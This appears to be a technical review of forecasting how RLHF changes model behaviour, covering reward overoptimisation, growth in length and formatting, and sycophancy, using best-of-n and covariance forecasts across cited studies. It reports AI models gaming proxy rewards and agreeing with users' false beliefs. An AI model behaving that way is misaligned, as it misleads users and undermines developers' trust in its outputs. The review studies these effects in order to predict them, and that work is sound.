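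Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which raised the KL from about 6 nats to 10. However, the formula predicts gold reward, and they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward that the methods were optimising.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold reward and to make it worse again. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL values for the two methods can't be converted at a fixed rate, but their scales are very different. Best-of-60,000 is 10 nats from the starting policy, while Bai and colleagues mention KL values of up to 100 for their PPO runs.

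Gao and colleagues argue that KL is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a change unrelated to reward still adds to the KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. This is a problem for forecasts too, because scored samples show which behaviours the reward favours but not what else training will change.

Matching best-of-n to PPO by proxy reward works better than matching by KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though not identical. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to produce the same gold reward, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. A developer using best-of-n as a stand-in for a training run should therefore choose the n that gives the run's expected proxy reward, not its expected KL. For long runs, the n required may be too large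 to be practical.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of PPO experiments. In that group, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, and its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a model's KL from its starting point matters more to quality than the penalty coefficient β used in training.

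### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve for reinforcement learning to direct preference optimisation and similar methods. With quality measured by GPT-4's judgements, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, so the slower decline also occurs with methods other than PPO.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues found one and tested it on both best-of-n and the tilted optimum. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The team increased the number of comparisons used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest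 gold reward that each method reached.

This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies with noise-free labels, that rule explained 99% of the variation under both methods. With realistic noise in the labels, it explained about 95%. In the theoretical model, 300,000 comparisons can support gains up to a KL of about 13 nats at most.

Aouad and colleagues trained no policy; both methods only reweighted the same samples. Their result supports using best-of-n as a substitute for the tilted optimum, at least when estimating peak quality. It also suggests that the differences Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO are more likely to come from the path that training takes than from the optimum itself. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies measured different things.

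Best-of-n can also reveal a coming decline in quality, if n is large enough. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n increases, the average gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A developer who has gold scores for the samples can therefore look for a single peak. But if the peak lies beyond the largest n the developer can sample, the scores will show only the rise.

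### The same reward models with both methods

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used the same reward models for best-of-n and PPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. On a third task, summarising news articles accurately, they used only PPO. They started from a T5 model for the summaries and an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model for the assistant, both already fine-tuned on good answers. PPO ran for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, with a range of KL coefficients. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data.

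The table gives the judge's average score for the Reddit summaries, with a single reward model guiding the optimisation.

| Reward model size | Best-of-64 | PPO, β = 0.5 | PPO, β = 0.1 | PPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.24 | −0.97 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| 770 million | 0.28 | −0.79 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 3 billion | 0.59 | −0.74 | 0.79 | 1.73 |

Best-of-64 ranks the three sizes of reward model in the same order as PPO at every β shown, but anyone would have guessed that larger reward models work better. With the smallest reward models (first row), best-of-64 beat the starting policy on 68.5% of prompts, so a developer would have expected training to improve the summaries. However, PPO at a β of 0.01 scored well below the run at 0.5, which had stayed closest to the starting policy.

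The best-of-n samples showed little sign of this. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored the winning summaries with other reward models of the same size, pretrained from different random seeds than the selecting model. At the smallest size, the gain in score under these models was 83% of the selecting model's gain at n = 2 and 80% at n = 64. The selecting model therefore overestimated the gains, but by a proportion that barely grew with n. During PPO, however, agreement between reward models fell as training went on, especially when β was small.

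Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how PPO had changed the outputs. The assistant's use of lists rose to about 50% of answers under three of the five reward models and under a combination of all five. The combined reward doubled both the length of Reddit summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. These measurements all come from PPO runs, with no matching figures for best-of-n, so they don't show whether best-of-n would have revealed the same changes. This matters because other researchers have used best-of-n to test predictions about sycophancy and as a baseline for PoEM.

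Sampling could at least have shown the increase in lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers were lists. If the starting policy wrote them equally often and every list outscored every other answer, best-of-8 would already produce lists 49% of the time. The preference data alone gave no reason to expect an increase, because lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones. A forecast has to use the reward model's scores, since these may be higher for features that the annotators did not prefer.

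### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Some developers make best-of-n the target of training rather than hoping that training will match it. The simplest approach is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which continues ordinary next-token training on the answers that best-of-n selects. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the trained model would match best-of-n exactly, so a forecast from the starting policy's samples would be right.

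Training can fall well short of best-of-n sampling. Gui and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model that they had first fine-tuned on answers people preferred. In theory, best-of-8 sampling wins 89% of comparisons with the starting model, at a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. Training on the winning samples alone improved the model only marginally.

A second method trained the model on the best and worst of the eight answers together. Under true best-of-8, the best answer gains an average of about 18 nats in log-probability relative to the worst, and the training pushed the model towards that figure. The model learned more from the same data this way, but the target fixes only the relative change in the two answers' log-probabilities, so the model could meet it by making both less likely, as long as the worst answer fell further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability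 tended to go to very long answers.

A side effect of the training method made those very long answers more likely, so the reward model need not have favoured them. A length forecast based on the covariance between length and reward would not have predicted this effect.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, combines the two kinds of training. It came closer to best-of-8 than either did alone, and one of the resulting dialogue models won about 85% of its comparisons with little change in average response length. Models trained with direct preference optimisation or a related method reached similar win rates only with responses nearly twice the original length. Estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length, so a small KL does not guarantee that a visible behaviour has stayed the same. The experiments did not include PPO or another online policy-gradient method.

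Sessa and colleagues compared models trained with their method, BOND, to best-of-n sampling and found that how closely the two matched depended on the training objective. In tests on news summaries with n = 8, they measured the KL divergence in both directions, from the trained model to best-of-8 and from best-of-8 to the trained model. Minimising a mixture of the two divergences lowered both, but minimising only one of them did not lower both.

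They then trained Gemma 7B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with a version of BOND and with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm set up here much like RLOO. Both used the same reward model. They tried KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1 for REINFORCE, and BOND obtained more reward for the same KL at every setting. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding, from a different algorithm and an older model, that policy-gradient training uses extra KL.

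The version of BOND used for Gemma repeatedly trains the model towards best-of-2 of a recent copy of itself, updating the copy along the way. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would equal best-of-1,024, at a KL of about 5.9 nats from the starting policy. In the summarisation tests, these repeated small steps gave essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL as aiming directly at a larger n. A few samples per prompt are enough to forecast the first round, but forecasting all ten would take either more than 1,000 samples per prompt from the starting policy or a fresh set from the partly trained model.

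## How well were length and formatting forecast?

Length and formatting are good first tests for a forecast, partly because programs can count them reliably. Forecasts from scored samples were mostly right about the direction of change, and in the most direct test they were also right about most of the relative sizes. For some individual reward models, though, the observed change was more than twice the forecast.

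### Length in early PPO runs

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train instruction-tuned Llama-7B models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains comparisons of synthetic replies in conversations. Training raised the mean response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

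Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bins and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer answers. The WebGPT figure is rough because few trained answers were as short as the original ones. It was 15% in a run with three times the KL coefficient, which kept answers shorter. Answers on Stack had less room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

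The study's figures allow a rough retrospective test of forecasting, though that was not its purpose. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt, both for the three original reward models and for versions retrained in ways that might weaken the preference for length. This correlation has the same sign as the covariance in a forecast. Each cell below gives the correlation, followed by the mean length after PPO.

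| Reward model | WebGPT (start: 100) | Stack (start: 203) | RLCD (start: 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens |
| Data balanced by length | −0.13, no result | −0.09, 148 tokens | 0.62, 82 tokens |
| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 0.35, 139 tokens | 0.37, 256 tokens | 0.43, 112 tokens |
| About half the data, chosen by model confidence | 0.67, 141 tokens | 0.31, 244 tokens | 0.57, 97 tokens |

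The sign of the correlation correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter in all 11 cases with a result. Always guessing "longer" would have been right in ten, missing only the balanced Stack model, which made answers shorter. Rankings were less reliable. On WebGPT and Stack, a higher correlation always went with longer answers, but on RLCD the order was nearly reversed (Spearman correlation −0.8).

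The preference data alone would have predicted length less accurately. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs, yet the original WebGPT reward model correlated more strongly with length and lengthened answers far more.

Reweighting also could not have predicted the full increase in length in the WebGPT run. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, the mean length was 141 tokens, which is the highest mean that reweighting eight answers per prompt can give. PPO reached 230 tokens. A covariance forecast can go higher, but it has to extrapolate beyond the samples, and its multiplier depends on the run. With the same reward model and three times the KL coefficient, PPO reached only 120 tokens.

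### Formatting, from preference data to trained models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a preference for bold text and lists from a reward model's training data to the answers of trained policies. They removed every pair containing these formats from a preference dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When the added list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred the version with a list in 77.5% of test pairs, up from 51%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

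Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models, one trained without the added pairs and three with them, to select answers from Llama-3-8B-it, an instruction-tuned model. Bold text and lists both became more common as n increased with all four reward models. With the reward model trained to favour both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also trained the same starting model by direct preference optimisation on the best and worst of five sampled answers. This increased both formats under all four reward models, so best-of-n had correctly forecast the direction of change in every case.

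The reward-weighted forecast would have been much less useful for predicting the size of the changes in the PPO experiment, which started from a different model that rarely used bold text. PPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 0.37% to 22.7%, and the share with lists from 27% to 47%. Even if every answer with bold text scored higher than every answer without it, best-of-16 would produce bold text at most 6% of the time, and best-of-n would need an n of about 70 to reach 22.7%. A sample of 3,200 answers would include only about 12 with bold text, too few to estimate a covariance well.

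The same pattern appears in released models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured formatting at successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points respectively during preference training. It stayed flat in the final stage, which rewards answers based on a program's checks rather than a reward model.

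### A controlled test

These experiments show that scores contain information about what training will do, but none of them fixed a forecast in advance. Wang and colleagues did so in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They deliberately changed how strongly a reward model favoured four features of an answer:

- headers and bold text, counted together
- list markers
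- a closing summary
- a closing list of links or references

The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at six checkpoints from separate training runs. At these checkpoints, its answers averaged about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers, so both counts had room to rise or fall. About 39% of answers ended with a summary, but only 3% with a list of links.

To change a preference, Wang and colleagues copied existing answers, deleting one feature and nothing else. They then trained new reward models on pairs of unedited answers and copies, labelling each pair with the probability that the unedited answer was better. For the placebo, they calculated this probability from the original reward model's scores, so the label was 50% if the two versions scored equally. To strengthen the preference for headers, they added four points to the score of the version with headers before calculating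 the label, which turns 50% into 98%. To weaken it, they subtracted four points, which turns 50% into 2%.

All the new reward models trained on the same 5,997 pairs in the same order, and only the labels differed. The pairs included the original reward model's 3,000 training pairs, about 600 deletions of each feature and 600 deletions of a random sentence. The random deletions were meant to keep the score for ordinary content steady.

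Wang and colleagues trained reward models for eight of the 16 possible combinations of four preferences, each set high or low. They chose the eight so that each feature was high in four models and every pair of settings for two features occurred equally often. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the individual features. The low setting for links left that preference unchanged because the policy already used almost no links.

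Retraining changed the preferences less than the labels implied, so Wang and colleagues used the measured scores in their forecasts rather than the intended changes. They then ran RLOO for 200 steps from each checkpoint with the placebo and each of the eight edited reward models, for a total of 54 runs. They measured the outcome as the difference from the placebo run on 500 prompts that the policy had not trained on, averaged over steps 160 to 200.

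### A rival forecast from prices

Wang and colleagues compared the covariance forecast with another that seems just as reasonable. They call the average drop in score when someone deletes a feature its "price". If an edit raises the price of headers, one would expect more headers, and also more of anything that tends to occur with headers. The price forecast therefore multiplies the change in each feature's price by that feature's covariance with the behaviour of interest, and adds up the results:

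change in f ≈ multiplier × sum over features j of [ Cov(f, feature j) × change in price of j ].

If the edit changes only these rewards, and the score is the sum of the features' contributions, this gives the same answer as the covariance forecast. In practice the two can disagree, even on direction. Suppose a policy gives four equally likely answers to a prompt, and an edit lowers the reward for headers by one point. Retraining also happens to add 0.8 points for every 100 tokens.

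| Answer | Change from the price of headers | Full change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, no headers | 0 | +0.8 |
| 200 tokens, no headers | 0 | +1.6 |
| 200 tokens, headers | −1 | +0.6 |
| 300 tokens, headers | −1 | +1.4 |

Answers with headers are longer on average, so the forecast based only on the penalty for headers is that answers will get shorter (a covariance of −25). The full change in score also includes a bonus for length, and its covariance with length is +15, so the forecast based on it is that answers will get longer. Deleting headers would not reveal the bonus, because it barely changes an answer's length.

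Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) argue in *RATE* that the right way to find out what a reward model favours is to measure the causal effect of a single attribute on its score. If negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing their average score with that of positive reviews mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. RATE uses a language model to rewrite an answer with one attribute changed, then to rewrite it again with the attribute changed back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites with each other, so that side effects such as corrected typos cancel out on average.

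A causal effect is better for explaining a reward model's scores, but the mixture can be more useful for forecasting, because training acts on whole answers, including their typos.

### Results of the main test

Two of the eight edited reward models made answers grow until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues excluded these two models under a rule they had set in advance. That left 24 changes, one for each combination of six reward models and four features. For 20 of these changes, the covariance forecast had the same sign at all six checkpoints, and all 20 forecast directions were right. At steps 20 to 30, 18 of the 20 had been right.

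This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the price forecast was also right in 20 out of 20 cases by the end. For headers and lists, anyone who knew which preferences the researchers had strengthened or weakened could have guessed all 12 directions without sampling any answers.

The sizes distinguish the two methods better. The table gives the explained share for the three features Wang and colleagues had chosen as their main outcomes, with one scale factor per feature.

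| | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The price forecast was more accurate on headers, so the covariance forecast's overall advantage comes mainly from length. As in the four-answer example, length had no price because it can't be deleted without changing the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models that rewarded headers more strongly also gave higher scores to the longer answers that contain them. The price forecast leaves out this extra reward, and for two of the six reward models it predicted that length would fall when it actually rose.

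Some results support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues added the measured change in the price of ordinary content to both forecasts, the share explained by the price forecast rose from 50% to 73%, while the share explained by the covariance forecast stayed at 82%. This suggests that the covariance forecast already included something the price forecast lacked.

The effect of one feature on a reward model's score also depends on which other features are present. On average, deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The covariance forecast doesn't need to add up separate effects because it uses the score of the whole answer.

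The scoring method affected the covariance forecast less than it affected the price forecast. With a single scale factor for all three features, the covariance forecast still explained 82% and the price forecast 45%. Including the two excluded reward models gave 83% and 15%, so excluding them mostly helped the price forecast.

The price forecast did better than the other method, by 69% to 38%, only when the analysis left out length, included summaries and links, and used one scale factor for all features. This was mainly because links were so rare that they needed a much smaller factor than the other features. With separate factors, the two methods explained 81% and 75%.

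### How large the errors were

The next table gives the covariance forecast and the observed change for each of the six reward models, averaged over checkpoints. The first column shows whether the researchers strengthened (+), weakened (−) or left alone (0) the preference for headers, lists, summaries and links, in that order. The unit is the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, which for length is roughly 80 tokens.

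| Preferences changed | Headers: forecast | Headers: observed | Lists: forecast | Lists: observed | Length: forecast | Length: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − 0 | −0.54 | −1.45 | −0.63 | −0.19 | +0.62 | +1.28 |
| − + − + | −0.82 | −1.72 | +1.92 | +1.95 | +1.17 | +1.54 |
| + − − + | +1.24 | +1.02 | −0.15 | −0.30 | +1.54 | +1.18 |
| + − + 0 | +0.71 | +0.37 | −0.48 | −0.52 | +0.72 | +0.54 |
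| + + − 0 | +1.33 | +1.26 | +1.66 | +2.05 | +1.67 | +2.01 |
| + + + + | +0.85 | +0.51 | +0.90 | +0.57 | +1.03 | +0.81 |

The first row has the worst errors. Headers fell almost three times as much as forecast, lists fell less than a third as much, and length rose twice as much. A developer using this forecast would have correctly expected longer answers with fewer headers, which is useful and not obvious, but would have badly misjudged the amounts. Headers fell at least twice as much as forecast under both reward models with a weaker preference for them, although the early changes had been close to the forecast.

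The explained share compares a forecast with the assumption that nothing changes, which is easy to beat when everything changes. A tougher rival is a guess based only on the signs in the first column. It would predict the same rise in headers wherever the researchers strengthened that preference and an equal fall wherever they weakened it, and likewise for lists. For length it would predict the same increase every time. With one fitted size per feature, this guess explains 77% of the squared changes in the table, compared with 88% for the covariance forecast. (The covariance figure is higher than 82% because averaging over checkpoints removes some noise.)

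By this standard, the samples contributed most to the forecast for lists, where the covariance explains 95% and the simple guess 59%. For headers, the simple guess does slightly better, at 83% to the covariance's 76%. For length, the covariance explains 91% and the guess 87%, but the guess depends on assuming that length will rise in all six cases. That was not obvious in advance, particularly for the reward model with three weakened preferences. The covariance forecast correctly predicted the direction of change every time.

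Part of the rise in length probably came from larger RLOO updates. RLOO makes larger updates when scores differ more, and retraining gave some reward models a wider spread of scores, up to 1.56 times the placebo's. The three reward models with the widest spread also produced the largest increases in length.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment from three checkpoints with the spreads equalised. The average increase in length for those three fell from 134 to 68 tokens, partly because the placebo's answers were longer than before. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the changes in the repeat and the price forecast explained 59%, a much smaller advantage than in the main test.

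The covariance forecast also missed a smaller effect. Among answers to the same prompt, those with more headers tended to have more list markers, so strengthening either preference should increase both features. Strengthening the preference for headers did increase lists early in training, by 0.27 standard deviations, but strengthening the preference for lists reduced headers by 0.12. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, in which each feature adds less reward when the other is present. Both effects had faded by step 200.

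### New reward models and a different algorithm

In their main test, Wang and colleagues fitted the scale factors to the same runs they were scoring. They also tried a harder test, in which they kept those factors fixed and replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with one of three better ones. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. This harder test is closer to what developers do, since nobody had designed the new reward models to change formatting in a particular way.

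With three checkpoints, the covariance forecast had a consistent sign for seven changes, and all seven signs were correct. With the scale fixed beforehand, it explained 66% of the squared changes in headers, lists and length. Refitting the scale raised this to 77%, compared with 30% for the price forecast. Wang and colleagues had originally planned only the three-checkpoint analysis. They later added the other three checkpoints, and the share explained with the original scale rose to 74%.

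All three new reward models increased formatting and length, as forecast, even though they scored quality more accurately than the one they replaced. With the two Qwen models, the rise in headers was about 1.3 times the forecast. With the Llama model, it was 3.5 times the forecast, but that forecast was only 0.22 standard deviations, so a modest error produced a large ratio.

These results are the best evidence that the method can predict the sizes of changes as well as their proportions. But the fixed scale came from the same policy, algorithm, learning rate and number of steps, so it might not carry over to a different setup. In other runs, Wang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that it affected where the changes levelled off but had little effect on how fast they began.

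The forecast also worked with GRPO. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of the six edited reward models from three checkpoints. They adjusted the forecast to divide each score by the standard deviation for its prompt, as GRPO does, and fixed this version before the runs. It correctly predicted the direction of all 22 changes that had a consistent sign and explained 75% of the squared changes, compared with 55% for the price forecast.

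GRPO cancels differences in the overall spread of scores, so its results suggest that the covariance forecast's advantage does not depend only on those differences. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation made little difference to the forecast. By step 200 the ordinary covariance explained the same share as the divided version, and at one checkpoint it explained more (77% against 70%).

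### Effects of an edit and total change

These tests all measured the effect of changing the reward model, not total drift. Hamidieh and colleagues came closer to forecasting total drift with PoEM, which combines models that have already finished training. They trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO to answer maths problems correctly and another on a reward for length. Combining the two predicted the results of training on mixtures of both rewards to within 15 tokens for mean length and 1.3 percentage points for accuracy. The better of the two trained models, used alone as a prediction, could be off by 88 tokens.

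A forecast for length alone can also miss why an edit is harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted four or eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident in them and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these two changes happened without the penalty.

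A developer could forecast the direction of the length change here without samples, because the covariance of length with a penalty on length is always negative as long as answers vary in length. The effect on confidence depends on the samples. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the spread of scores, the penalty should make the model more confident if its shorter answers are already more confident. A developer could check this before training, but only if they thought to measure confidence.

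The starting point may matter as much as the choice of behaviours. The 600 steps of training before the main test had changed both the policy's answers and which ones the reward model scored highly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of run from its start at the instruction-tuned model. They deleted formatting from the answers to measure how much it contributed to the growing gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. They found no sign that it contributed under best-of-n sampling from the instruction-tuned model, with n up to 256, but it accounted for 35% of the gap after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

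A different reward model had a larger effect on length. When the same instruction-tuned policy was trained against a reward model based on Llama, its answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The successful forecasts covered changes of at most about two standard deviations, or 160 tokens.

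## How well was sycophancy forecast?

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For example, a sycophantic model will say yes when a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Many researchers also use the word for flattery, or for echoing opinions that are neither true nor false, and results for one kind often don't apply to another. The evidence on forecasts is thinner for sycophancy than for length. Researchers have forecast the direction of change but not its size, and in one comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning, one method increased the same kind of sycophancy that the other reduced.

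### The agreement gap

Suppose that every answer to a prompt either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. The agreement gap is the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting ones. The covariance forecast for a yes-or-no behaviour then becomes

change in sycophancy ≈ p × (1 − p) × agreement gap / β.

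Under weak optimisation pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average and falls if they score lower. Under strong pressure, rare answers with very high scores can reverse this. Shapira and colleagues point out that, because of the factor p × (1 − p), training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks.

The tilted optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exactly the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers divided by the same average over the correcting ones. If β were 1 and every agreeing answer scored exactly half a point more than every correcting one, this ratio would be 1.65, and sycophancy would rise from 50% to 62%, or from 5% to 8%.

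The smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the rise is β times the logarithm of the same ratio, or half a point in this example. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the optimal policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, but they did not train a model with it.

The forecast for a set of prompts is the average of p × (1 − p) × gap, so a minority of prompts can determine its direction. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a gap of +1 and the model agrees on them half the time, while the other 65% have a gap of −1 and the model agrees 5% of the time. With β at 1, sycophancy is forecast to rise by about 6 percentage points, even though correction earns the higher reward on most prompts.

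Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the annotators. If a reward model fits their choices perfectly, the agreement gap equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Log-odds weight one-sided comparisons heavily. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the gap is −0.1, so the forecast is that sycophancy will fall. Counting how often annotators side with the user can therefore give the wrong sign for the gap.

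### Agreement gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive gaps are using questions from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark built on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and mathematics. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

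For each prompt, the team sampled 64 answers from the model when it was instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when it was instructed to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three open reward models trained on human preferences, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The answers meant to support the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

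A reward model that gave no weight to agreement would show a positive gap on about half of the prompts by chance, so these reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. Some of the positive gaps are probably noise too, because with 64 answers on each side, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to give a small gap the wrong sign. The benchmark also contains prompts with no false belief, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

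The instructions may also have affected the gap. Models told to agree were also told not to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, which probably made their answers more assertive than usual. Shapira and colleagues warn that the reward models may have been responding to style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A forecast should account for style, but only as it appears in answers the starting policy gives without such instructions.

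Sampling equal numbers of both kinds of answer also discards p, the rate at which the model agrees without being told to. The instructed answers can show which kind the reward model scores higher, but the size of the change depends on p.

### From the gap to best-of-n and PPO

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different model, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This time the model answered without instructions to agree or correct. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as forecast.

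This is a narrow test because the same reward model divided the prompts and picked the winning answers. When the gap comes from the policy's own samples, best-of-n follows its covariance formula exactly. The uncertain part was whether a gap measured on one model's instructed answers would have the same sign for another model's ordinary answers. It did on average, so instructed answers can help with prompts where ordinary sampling produces too few agreeing answers to measure a gap.

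For reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues compared the same Llama model with a public checkpoint that other developers had trained from it with PPO. The PPO checkpoint was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Most gaps were negative, so a forecast based on a simple count would have been the opposite. The weighted forecast could still be right if the model's answers varied more on the prompts with positive gaps, or if those gaps were larger, as in the example with 35% of prompts.

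The paper reports the PPO result only for all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether PPO raised sycophancy on the prompts with positive gaps and lowered it on the others, which would be the decisive comparison. The checkpoint's name also refers to "segment" PPO, which suggests that its reward scored parts of answers. If so, its reward model was probably not one of the three that Shapira and colleagues used to measure the gap. The PPO result is consistent with their theory but is a very weak test of the forecast.

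### The Claude 2 preference model

An earlier study used one reward model for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the preference model (another name for a reward model) from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

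- Feedback sycophancy: the model comments more favourably on an argument when the user likes it.
- Answer sycophancy: the model's accuracy shifts with the answer that the user suggests.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the user attributes a poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the mistake although it knows the right one.

For best-of-n, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and varied n from 1 to 32. For reinforcement learning, it tracked the same measures in Claude 2 during training and in an older model with 52 billion parameters, which was trained against a different preference model. The direction of the best-of-n result for feedback comes from a post about the study with the same title.

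| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-n, Claude 2 preference model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, 52B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Best-of-n and the training of Claude 2 changed sycophantic feedback in the same direction but mimicry in opposite directions. A developer using best-of-n as a forecast would have expected training to make Claude 2 repeat fewer of its users' mistakes about poems, but it repeated more.

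There are at least two possible reasons, and both are compatible with the reweighting theory. First, the best-of-n samples came from a version of Claude 1.3, while Claude 2 was trained from a different starting policy, so both p and the agreement gap could have differed. Second, best-of-n applied the preference model directly to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning used a different mix. If that mix contained few poems attributed to the wrong author, any change on such poems had to generalise from other prompts. This is less of a problem for length, which is a property of every answer. Sharma and colleagues also note that the results depend on the prompt mix and the optimisation method.

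Even when sycophancy falls, a different preference model might reduce it further. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of their preference model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to comply. Best-of-n with the original consistently gave more sycophantic answers than best-of-n with this version. Developers choosing between two reward models need this kind of comparison, but the team did not train a model on the second version to see whether the difference persisted.

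The agreement gap can also depend on how well the starting policy writes its corrections, so the same preference model could reward agreement in a policy that corrects people curtly but discourage it in one that gives reasons. In a test with 266 misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model scored a persuasive agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. These agreeing answers were unusually strong, since each was the best of 4,096 samples by another preference model's score.

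Human preference data alone would not have been enough to predict whether sycophancy would rise or fall either. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that, other things being equal, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. When the user is wrong, an answer cannot both match their view and be truthful, so the outcome depends on which quality affects preferences more among the answers the policy gives.

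### Changes across training stages

Before these studies, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) had measured sycophancy at different points in RLHF. In its test, a user describes their background and views, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language. Agreement with the user did not increase consistently with more RLHF training, but it increased much more clearly with model size.

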